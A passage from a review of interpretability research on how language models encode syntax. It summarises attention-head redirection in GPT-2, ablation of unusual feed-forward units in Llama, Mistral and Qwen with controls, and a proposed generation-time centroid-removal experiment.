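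Removing a property at a low layer without doing harm is therefore poor evidence that BERT doesn't need it there. These layer-by-layer results also come from the original removal method, so they should be repeated with mean projection or LEACE before anyone relies on the exact peaks.

### Interventions in generative models

In generative models, researchers have mostly disabled or redirected parts of the network instead of removing a property from the hidden states. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four attention heads in GPT-2, between layers 2 and 6 of 12. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head separately weights the earlier tokens it draws on. These four usually attend from a verb to its subject.

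"The flower by the bed is" could continue with "blooming", which fits the flower, or "made", which fits the bed. Timkey and Linzen forced the four heads to attend only to "bed", then scored GPT-2's predictions on a scale from 0, as if the bed were the only noun, to 1, as if the flower were. The average over 46 such sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the first noun as the subject.

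In 12% of resampled comparisons, redirecting four random heads affected this score more than redirecting these four did, which is too often to conclude that the four are special. On a second measure, based on all possible next words, the four had a slightly larger effect than random heads. Information about the subject probably reaches the prediction by other routes too. A component can therefore track syntax without the model depending on that component.

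Other units seem to matter more. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied the small network in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They selected the 1% of units whose values over ordinary text were least like a bell curve and set only their negative values to zero. All three models became much worse at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

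As a control, they altered a much larger number of ordinary units (40% of them in Llama), until the model predicted ordinary text about as badly as it had with the special units altered. Grammar stayed largely intact, but performance on tests of reasoning and general knowledge suffered more. In Llama, errors on those tests rose by about 11 points, compared with 4 for the special units. This is good evidence that altering the special units didn't harm grammar just by making the model worse overall.

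When Kong and colleagues altered four of Llama's layers at a time, changes to the early layers had the largest effect. This may be because syntax comes early, but early changes might also do more harm because they pass through every later layer, and the study found that small errors build up along the way. Separating these explanations would require running the same test on the ordinary units, layer by layer.

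The size of such effects also varies between models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) reports that disabling units that respond to particular points of grammar lowered accuracy by 20.9% in a Gemma model but by only 0.8% in a DeepSeek model, where the effects were inconsistent.

These experiments measured the next word or the choice between two given sentences. Acevedo and colleagues leave the use of their centroids during text generation for later work. Researchers could remove a meaning centroid at one layer, let the model continue the text, and check whether it stays grammatical but loses the topic. Removing a syntax centroid should disrupt the grammar but keep the topic. Repeating this at every layer, with unrelated centroids as a control, would show where the model depends on each component. This experiment would be harder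 than the tests on BERT, because every word the model writes becomes part of its input and may bring back the removed information.
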